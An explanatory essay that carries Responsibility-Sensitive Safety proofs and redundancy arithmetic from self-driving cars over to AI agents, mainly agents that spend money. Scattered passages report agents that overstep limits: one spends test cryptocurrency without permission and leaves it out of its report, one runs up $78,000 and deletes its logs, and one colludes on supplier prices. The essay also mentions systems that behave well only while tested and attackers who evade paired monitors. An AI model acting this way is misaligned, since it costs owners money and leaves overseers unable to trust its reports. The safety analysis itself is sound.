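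The same problem affects AI agents. An email address with one wrong character in thirty also has an error of about 3 per cent, but the message goes to a stranger.

Two kinds of mistake matter for safety. A safety-critical miss occurs when the car treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when it treats a safe situation as dangerous. A ghost can cause a crash if the car brakes hard at high speed while another car is close behind.

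### Multiplying small failure rates

The paper's target is one such mistake per billion hours of driving. The average American driver drives less than 300 hours a year, so at that rate they would have to drive for more than three million years to expect one. Testing this target directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a cheaper method. Engineers build three sensing systems separately, using different technologies, and the car accepts the majority's view of whether a situation is dangerous. Let p be the highest probability that any one system makes a safety-critical miss in an hour, and assume the same limit for ghosts. The majority is wrong only if at least two systems make the same kind of mistake. If their failures are independent, the probability that a given pair fails together is at most p². The paper allows for some dependence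 by multiplying this by a factor c. With three possible pairs and two kinds of mistake, the total probability is at most:

6cp²

If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. Testing each system to this level takes on the order of 10⁵ hours of recorded driving instead of 10⁹.

Engineers can also reuse the recordings whenever they update the sensing software. The paper argues that how a car drives has only a minor effect on what its sensors detect, so recordings of human drivers are good enough. An AI agent's actions have more effect on its inputs, because what it reads next depends on what it has just searched for or opened. Recordings of one version may therefore not represent what the next version will encounter.

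The figure of 10⁵ hours is only a rough guide. By the same arithmetic that the paper uses to argue against relying on mileage, a system that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100,000 hours without a failure. Engineers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher. The formula also squares p, so if the true rate is three times what engineers think, the bound rises ninefold, to more than five times the target.

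### When sensors fail together

The method depends heavily on c, which measures how often two systems fail together relative to how often they would by chance. With p at one in 100,000, the bound meets the target only if c is below about 1.7.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect little dependence. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there, so the two make different mistakes. They add that a car would slow down in heavy fog because its affected sensors would report that driving fast was dangerous, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do less harm. These arguments are sensible, but they don't give a value for c.

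A shared cause can make joint failures much more common. Suppose each system fails once in 100,000 hours on average, but only during the 1 per cent of hours with dense fog, when its probability of failing is one in 1,000 per hour. Even if the failures are otherwise independent, a given pair now fails together once in 100 million hours instead of once in 10 billion. That makes c equal to 100 and the bound 60 times the target. Testing each system separately would still show the same failure rate as before.

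Weather is only one possible cause. A faulty clock could put the wrong time on every sensor's readings, or all three development teams' training data could lack examples of the same unusual vehicle.

Engineers would struggle to measure c directly. To meet the target, a pair of systems can fail together no more than about once in six billion hours, and confirming this from ordinary driving would take more data than the method was supposed to save. Engineers can learn faster by testing in conditions where they expect shared failures, although this helps only with causes that somebody has thought of. In the example, the pair fails together about once in a million hours of fog, which is still rare but much easier to study.

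Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication as an example of how to strengthen evidence from tests, noting that the failures must be independent. They suggest it could also apply to several AI models that look for malicious inputs. If two models each miss one attack in 1,000 and their misses are independent, only one attack in a million gets past both. If they have the same blind spots, one in 1,000 still gets past both, and the second model adds nothing. Models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, and an attacker can search for an input that gets past both.

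### What Waymo's driving record shows

Sensor tests leave out the rest of the car, so counting crashes is also useful. The RSS researchers estimated that a self-driving car would need to drive more than 30 million miles to show that it matched human drivers on fatal crashes, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. They also warned that miles on empty roads are weak evidence of safety. They had similar doubts about counting test drivers' interventions, because near misses may not predict rare, difficult crashes.

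Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows its crash rates and its estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

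There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers in these areas. The reduction in serious crashes is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes alone. By the RSS paper's figures, human drivers would have had about nine fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles, which should be enough to show a large improvement. The paper's rounded rate for human drivers therefore probably overstates the risk on these streets. Testing the claim of a thousandfold improvement would take 30 billion miles, and Waymo has driven less than 1 per cent of that. At five million miles a week, the rest would take more than a century.

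Independent researchers also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

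These comparisons have limits that matter for a safety guarantee. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets rather than freeways, in cities with little snow. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo also combines the driving records of many versions of its software, whereas the RSS researchers argued that any change to the planning software restarts the count of miles. Waymo replies that studies of other safety technology combine versions too, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes. For a new release, the combined record mainly shows that Waymo's process for approving software has worked well so far.

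Crash totals also don't test what RSS guarantees, which is only that the car won't be to blame for a crash. Waymo's smallest clear improvement in injury crashes is in front-to-rear collisions, the type that the first RSS rule addresses. Its cars were in 88 of these, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. At intersections, the figures were 15 and 404. But the front-to-rear total includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, and Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault.

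Some of Waymo's research does separate the driver who starts a crash from the other driver involved. The company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The remaining 18 per cent fit the RSS researchers' view that no car can avoid every crash that someone else starts, though the result depends on how realistic the simulation was.

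### What regulators ask for

Regulators have not settled on either formal proof or miles driven as the way to show that a driverless vehicle is safe. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. They must also monitor their vehicles after release and equip them to record safety data. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

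The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a document that sets out safety claims and the arguments and evidence for each. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rules, an authority reviews this document and checks whether the manufacturer has considered all reasonably foreseeable conditions. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. One version of the rules binds countries that apply it, such as members of the European Union, and the other is a template that countries including the United States and China can choose to adopt.

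The minutes of a March 2026 meeting, as GlobalAutoRegs reproduces them, describe the drafts as relying less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring. A manufacturer could include an RSS proof as one argument in its safety case. Reviewers would then want evidence for the assumed braking limits and the sensors' accuracy.

Britain sets a similar standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

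Waymo's crash comparison doesn't show whether its cars meet this standard, because being safer than the average driver is easier than being as safe as a careful one. RSS is closer to what these regulators want in this respect, since it tries to define what a careful driver would do. The recorded data could also help test RSS. An investigator could check whether a car made the proper response, and a regulator could count how often other drivers broke the limits RSS assumes.

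An AI agent's developer could do the same by giving reviewers the proof, the evidence for each assumption and a plan for monitoring the agent after release. If monitoring showed that an assumption failed more often than expected, the developer would have to revise the safety case, even if the agent had not yet caused harm.

### How far RSS has reached the road

Mobileye builds RSS into its self-driving technology. In 2018 the Chinese technology company Baidu announced that it would add RSS to Apollo, the driving system that Wang and colleagues later used to test AgentSpec. But a company's decision to adopt the rules doesn't show how strictly its cars enforce them or what values they use for the assumed limits.

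Waymo's record also doesn't show that RSS prevents crashes, because Waymo says it bases its approval decisions on its own safety framework. A good test would compare similar cars with and without the rules, or measure how often cars that follow them still crash. American data can't currently support even the second test. IIHS found that companies must report crashes but not how far they drive, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS concluded that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

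### Whether RSS covers pedestrians

RSS accounts for pedestrians, contrary to what one commenter on Manheim's post claimed. The RSS paper assumes limits on how pedestrians can move and gives each one possible routes and a priority that depends on the road and any traffic lights.

In one example, a pedestrian is running along a residential road at 10 km/h. The model assumes that in an emergency they will take half a second to respond and then slow down in a straight line. Their possible paths form a triangle, and a car must not enter their route within it. If the car enters the route beyond the triangle and the pedestrian runs into it without stopping, the pedestrian is responsible.

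The paper gives the length of this triangle as about 15 metres, but its stated response time and acceleration limits produce a length of only about 5 metres. The larger figure is more cautious, so the discrepancy wouldn't make a car dangerous, but a reviewer would need to know which figure the software used. Checking the general proof wouldn't reveal the discrepancy, because the proof works for any values.

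A stronger objection is that real pedestrians may not behave as the model assumes, even though the model includes them. A small child may not slow down in a straight line, and few people would hold the child responsible for the crash. The machine-checked proofs by Strauss and Mitsch also cover only two cars in one lane, so the rules for pedestrians have not had as much formal checking. Anyone who claims that a specification "covers" something should say whether the definitions include it, whether a proof includes it and whether anyone has compared the assumptions about it with real behaviour.

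### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

A broader objection is that driving is an unusually easy case. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete sets of symbolic rules that a proof would need. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very hard for software to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions. He concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

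RSS largely avoids this difficulty because it needs few measurements, whereas a proof about medical advice would need a model of the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the guaranteed probability of safety over n steps as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the error rate per step. Keeping this probability high over many steps therefore requires a very low error rate. The table gives the probability for two values of ε and different values of n.

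| Number of steps | Model wrong once in a million steps | Model wrong once in 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

A model that is wrong once in a million steps guarantees safety over a million steps with a probability of only 37 per cent. The RSS researchers' software makes a decision ten times a second, so it would reach a million steps in about 28 hours. By this calculation, their target of one failure in a billion hours would require a model that is wrong only about three times in 100 trillion steps, a rate nobody could confirm by testing.

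The 63 per cent figure is an upper limit on the system's chance of causing harm, because the calculation treats every error in the model as if it led to harm. Many errors are harmless, and some make the system more cautious. If only one error in 1,000 could hide a danger, the guarantee after a million steps would rise from 37 to 99.9 per cent. The RSS paper similarly separates errors that matter for safety from those that affect only comfort. Someone still has to show that dangerous errors are that rare, and an optimiser or attacker may look for them.

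Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, including Ammann and Manheim, accept that their proofs are conditional. They argue that a model can be useful without describing everything, just as RSS can set a safe distance without predicting when the front car will brake.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a set of world models instead of one. If a system meets its specification in every model in the set, it is safe as long as at least one is accurate. This helps when experts disagree about how something works, but not when all the models leave out the same thing, just as a second sensor doesn't help if it fails for the same reason as the first.

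Bridges have been cited as evidence that better theory can make engineering safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. As engineers came to understand bridges better, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4 per cent per decade, even without a perfect model of every beam. But an attacker or a capable optimiser may search for the weakest part of a safety model, which traffic crossing a bridge doesn't do. The comparison is therefore better evidence for using approximate models with safety margins than for relying on them against an adversary.

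Testing an AI system without using a world model also depends on assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations unlike those in its tests, and they warn that a deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof that limits the system's actions can hold regardless of how the system behaves in tests. The world model still needs testing, but it won't change during a test, which is an advantage as long as an untrusted AI system didn't write the model.

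For an AI agent, developers can do some of this testing during normal work. Before each tool call, the world model predicts a set of possible results, and afterwards the software checks whether the actual result was in that set. If it was for all of three million representative calls, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the model is wrong no more than once in a million calls. The check would miss harmful effects that the software can't observe or that nobody recorded. The developer would also have to restart the count whenever a supplier changed the tool.

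## Applying the method to an AI agent that spends money

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a bank account and asks it to buy office supplies. The agent may sometimes choose the wrong printer paper, but the company wants one guarantee, that the agent will never overdraw the account.

This example is invented, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, but the problem is real. Mercury, a financial technology company, launched payment cards for AI agents in August, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that Walmart planned a feature for November that would let customers set spending limits for agents and require approval for purchases.

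### A rule that prevents an overdraft

Checking that the balance is above zero is not enough. An agent with £5,000 in the bank and £6,000 of unpaid orders will overdraw the account when the sellers collect their money, even if it never orders anything again. The rule therefore needs four other quantities:

- C is the value of the orders the agent has placed but not yet paid for.
- s is the fastest rate at which it can place orders.
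- ρ is the time it needs to stop ordering once the balance is too low.
- u is the largest surcharge that sellers may reasonably add, as a fraction of the price.

The balance is safe if it is at least:

(1 + u)(C + sρ)

Suppose C is £4,000, s is £50 per second, ρ is 60 seconds and u is 10 per cent. The agent could order another £3,000 of goods before it stops, bringing its unpaid orders to £7,000. With surcharges, these could cost £7,700, so a balance of £10,000 is safe.

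Like the safe-distance formula in RSS, this rule allows for what the agent has already set in motion, what it may do before it responds, and the worst that others may reasonably do.

| Driving | Purchasing |
|---|---|
| Gap to the car in front | Account balance |
| Crash | Overdraft |
| Distance the car needs to brake | C, money that will leave the account even if the agent stops ordering |
| Response time | ρ |
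| Limit on acceleration during the response time | s |
| Limit on how hard the front car brakes | u |
| Safe distance | Required balance |
| Dangerous situation | Balance below the required level |
| Proper response: brake, then stay stopped | Place no new orders until the balance is safe again |

The proof that this prevents an overdraft is again by induction:

1. The agent starts with a safe balance, which by definition covers all its unpaid orders and their surcharges.
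2. Paying for an order never makes a safe balance unsafe. The payment reduces the balance by at most the price plus 10 per cent, and it reduces the required balance by exactly that amount. Deposits only help, so only a new order can make the balance unsafe.
3. When that happens, the agent has up to 60 seconds to stop. Counting the order that made the balance unsafe, it can place at most £3,000 of orders in that time. The balance just before that order was enough to cover them, along with everything already unpaid.
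4. The agent starts ordering again only when the balance is safe, which returns the argument to the first step.

With £10,000 in the account, the agent can order about £2,090 more before the balance becomes unsafe. If it then orders at full speed for 60 seconds, it will have about £9,090 of unpaid orders. Surcharges of 10 per cent bring the bill to £10,000, which leaves the account empty but not overdrawn.

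The proof requires some conditions that are not in the formula. The limit of £50 per second must hold over every 60-second period, so no single order can exceed £3,000. The software must add each order to C as soon as the agent places it. Nobody else may take money from the account, which rules out bank charges and direct debits unless the company sets money aside for them.

The rule also restricts small purchases. Even with no unpaid orders, the agent needs £3,300 in the account before it may buy a pencil. Stopping is a good fallback for an agent that buys office supplies, but an agent that orders medicine for a hospital would need a different one.

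### How long real spending controls take to work

Software that checks each order before the agent sends it can make ρ almost zero, as long as the software has a current total of the agent's spending. Payment systems may not have that total immediately.

The payments company Stripe lets businesses issue cards to AI agents, with limits on the amount spent and the types of seller. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* warns that its running totals may lag behind actual spending by up to 30 seconds. At £50 per second, the agent could place £1,500 of orders in that time.

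Google's spending caps for its Gemini models have a delay of about ten minutes, and users pay for anything they spend over the cap in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). If the purchasing agent took ten minutes to stop, it would need a balance of £37,400 instead of £7,700.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* recommends setting a cap "slightly below" the most one can afford. The formula gives the size of the margin, which is large for an agent that spends quickly. At £50 per second, a ten-minute delay requires a margin of £30,000. Google also completes and charges for requests already under way when the cap takes effect, so C should include their cost.

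A company should measure ρ by testing the whole process, from the moment the balance becomes unsafe to the last charge, because the total may keep rising after access is cut off. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes a developer who reported that charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes even after they had deleted all the keys that gave access to the service. Usage may have continued, or the bill may have been late.

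Stripe also lets a company's own software approve or decline each purchase. By default, the software has two seconds to answer before Stripe applies the card's default rules, according to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*. The company should therefore choose those rules assuming that its own software has failed.

### How much a seller can add

In a card payment, the seller usually asks the bank to authorise an amount first and collects the money later. Spending controls apply only at authorisation, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*. In Stripe's example, a seller gets authorisation for $75 but collects $92.

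According to *Handle Overcaptures*, by the payments company Airwallex, card networks let restaurants and taxis collect up to 20 per cent more than the authorised amount. The limit is 15 per cent for hotels and many online purchases. Airwallex says it must honour these charges even if they exceed the customer's spending limit or make the balance negative.

The assumed surcharge of 10 per cent is therefore too low for an agent that pays by card. At 20 per cent the required balance rises to £8,400, so £10,000 is still safe. But car rental companies may add 15 per cent or $75, whichever is greater, so a $100 rental could cost $175. The formula would need a fixed allowance for each rental as well as a percentage.

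Hotels, airlines and car rental companies may also collect payment up to 31 days after authorisation, so their charges may have to stay in C for a month. The payments company Dakota handles a similar problem by counting scheduled payments against an agent's budget before it makes them. A payment due next month counts against next month's budget.

### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. A user who won't be present for a purchase can sign a mandate, a digital permission with conditions such as a maximum amount or a list of allowed sellers. The agent attaches the mandate to each purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code, rather than a language model, to check the mandate.

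A mandate can also include a budget for repeated purchases. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires that the new amount plus everything already spent under the mandate not exceed the maximum, and that the software add each approved amount to the total. A short induction can prove the invariant that total spending never exceeds the maximum, because spending starts at zero and no approved purchase takes it over.

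The proof works only if the software adds each approved amount to the total before it checks the next request. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it can approve both even when their sum exceeds the remaining budget.

The same document shows how a precise rule can still be ambiguous. It says the limits on a single purchase are whole numbers of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. It doesn't state the unit for the total budget. If someone enters 100000 to mean $1,000 in cents and the software reads it as dollars, the budget will be a hundred times too large. A proof about the budget check would not reveal this mistake.

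### Two agents on one account

Suppose the company now runs two purchasing agents on the same account. Each has £4,000 of unpaid orders, can order at £50 per second and takes 60 seconds to stop. Each calculates that it needs £7,700 and keeps ordering because the account holds £10,000, but together they need £15,400.

RSS can analyze cars in pairs because a driver who obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. That method does not work when two agents share an account, because their spending adds up. The rule has to use their combined unpaid orders and ordering rate, and the response has to stop both.

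Even a single agent can cause this problem by sending several payments at once. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) raises this possibility for the wallets that the internet company Cloudflare announced for AI agents. An owner can set an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment for each wallet. But several payments may each pass the allowance check before any of them reduces the allowance. When the article appeared in August, Cloudflare had not said how it would handle this, and the payment features were not yet available.

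Some products do limit combined spending. Stripe can apply one limit across all of a cardholder's cards, so a company could cap two agents' combined spending by giving them separate cards under the same cardholder. Dakota requires customers to set an overall limit before adding another recipient to an agent's permission. Dakota explains that each recipient would otherwise have a separate budget, so adding one would increase the total the agent could spend.

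Other limits do not combine in this way. AP2 tracks the budget for each mandate separately, so two $1,000 mandates can both be valid for an account that holds $1,500. Each Google Cloud cap covers one service in one project.

A company could also give each agent its own account. The proof for a single agent then applies to both, but the company has to keep £7,700 in each account, and an agent that runs short can't use the other's spare money.

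### A seller who breaks the assumption

If sellers added 50 per cent instead of 10, the £7,000 of orders in the original example would cost £10,500, and the account would be £500 overdrawn even though the agent followed its rule. If only one seller did this, on a £1,000 order, the total would be £8,100, which the account could cover. As in driving, spare margin may absorb a small violation, but the proof does not guarantee it.

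The company could assume a surcharge of 50 per cent from the start, which would raise the required balance to £10,500 and stop the agent from ordering with £10,000 in the account. It could also dispute the charge, which Stripe's customers have 110 days to do, but winning the dispute would return the money only after the overdraft.

A better solution is to make the assumption true. If the agent sends a fixed payment rather than letting the seller collect one, the seller cannot take more, and u is zero. A seller could still demand more money or refuse to deliver, but neither would overdraw the account.

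### A harmful purchase that passes the check

The balance rule would let the agent spend £200 on a dangerous chemical, because the rule measures only money. It would also let the agent buy from the wrong supplier. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper offer from another supplier, it can stay within its card limit and still exceed its authority.

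An AP2 mandate with a list of allowed sellers would catch that purchase. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a case it would miss, in which a purchasing agent looking for the lowest price agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they all pay suppliers. Competition law generally forbids such agreements between rival buyers. The agreement reduces spending, so every spending limit allows it, and an agent rewarded for saving money has a reason to make it. As in the verifier tax study, the checker can approve each step while the agent does something its owner never wanted.

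Adding more facts to the rule helps when software can look them up. Kamath and colleagues tested a shop policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but still tried to issue the PayPal refund. Agent-C looked up the original payment method and blocked the refund.

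The formal rule was still looser than the policy. The published condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and does not check that the card belongs to the customer. Another part of the system would have to check ownership.

A rule about one account also does not cover other money the agent can reach. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. A company therefore has to control access to every means of payment. It should also calculate C from bank and seller records, because an agent's own report of its spending may be incomplete.

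When an agent makes an unwanted purchase, someone has to work out whether it had permission. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised. AP2's signed mandates can supply the missing evidence, but its specification does not define how to resolve a dispute. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) criticises AP2 for offering no help when an agent makes an unapproved purchase.

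### How two other tasks compare

This method suits a purchasing agent because money is easy to measure and the agent can simply stop ordering. It is harder to apply to a coding agent with access to live systems, and harder still to an agent that gives strategic advice.

| | Purchasing agent | Coding agent | Strategic adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | An overdraft | Permanent loss of data or service | A decision that damages the organisation |
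| Margin | Balance above the required level | Tested backups, and the time since the last one | None that anyone can measure reliably |
| Main assumption | Sellers add no more than a set surcharge | Someone notices damage before it reaches every backup | Rivals, customers and staff react as expected |
| Fallback | Place no new orders | Stop making changes and restore a backup | Give no more advice, though people may already have acted on it |

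### A coding agent with access to live systems

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company had an agent correct errors in its accounts and let it change live billing databases. When the agent reached a corrupted entry, a formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted customers' transactions.

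A spending cap would have limited the bill, but at that average rate, a cap with a ten-minute delay would still have let the agent spend more than $8,000 over the limit. The cap also would not have reversed changes the agent had already made to the databases.

Backups can make many of those changes reversible, and they provide a margin that software can measure. Suppose an online shop receives 20 orders a minute, makes a tested backup every 15 minutes and needs 5 minutes to notice damage and cut off the agent. Restoring the last good backup would lose at most 20 minutes of data, or 400 orders. If the shop can recover that many orders from payment records or emails, it can let the agent make changes that the backup covers.

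The assumption that damage will be noticed within five minutes is the weak point. If the agent corrupts records that nobody reads for a month, every recent backup may contain the same errors. Restoring the database also would not recover the $50,000 or complete a customer's abandoned purchase. The agent should need a person's approval for actions that a backup can't reverse.

A coding agent may keep spending money after it stops placing orders. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an agent rented five large servers from Amazon to scan a hobbyists' network. The servers cost $6,531 in 24 hours, though Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Rented servers keep costing money until someone turns them off, so the proper response has to include shutting them down. Google Cloud's caps do not shut down computing and storage that are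 already running, so these continue to incur charges.

The ordering rate s is also hard to limit if an agent can start other agents. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a coding agent launched 826 tasks from one request, used about $78,000 of computing and deleted most of its logs. The average task cost about $94, so a $100 limit on each task might have stopped few of them. A limit on total spending would have worked, provided the agent could not change it or delete the records it relied on.

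### An agent that gives strategic advice

Suppose a retailer asks an agent whether to expand into another country. The agent recommends it, the retailer opens 30 shops, and two years later most of them are losing money. The advice may have been bad, or it may have been good advice followed by an unexpected recession.

The retailer can't calculate a required balance for this decision. No single quantity falls steadily as the advice gets closer to causing harm, so software has no threshold at which to stop the agent. The outcome depends on how competitors and customers respond, and they may respond differently because the retailer took the advice. Stopping the agent doesn't help once the losses are visible.

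The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a margin. If a designer blocks any recommendation below 90 per cent confidence, those that pass can still be wrong, and an agent rewarded for getting its advice approved may learn to sound more certain.

The designer can still guarantee narrower properties, though these don't show that the advice is good. Software can prevent the agent from signing contracts or moving money itself, and can check that its calculations are correct and that the documents it cites exist.

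The retailer can also limit how much it risks on the advice. It might open two shops first, with a budget of £500,000, and commit no more money until managers have reviewed the results. Part of the problem is then about spending again, and the balance rule can handle that part. The trial budget limits the money at risk, but not the damage to the retailer's reputation if the shops treat customers badly, or what the retailer loses by missing a better opportunity elsewhere.
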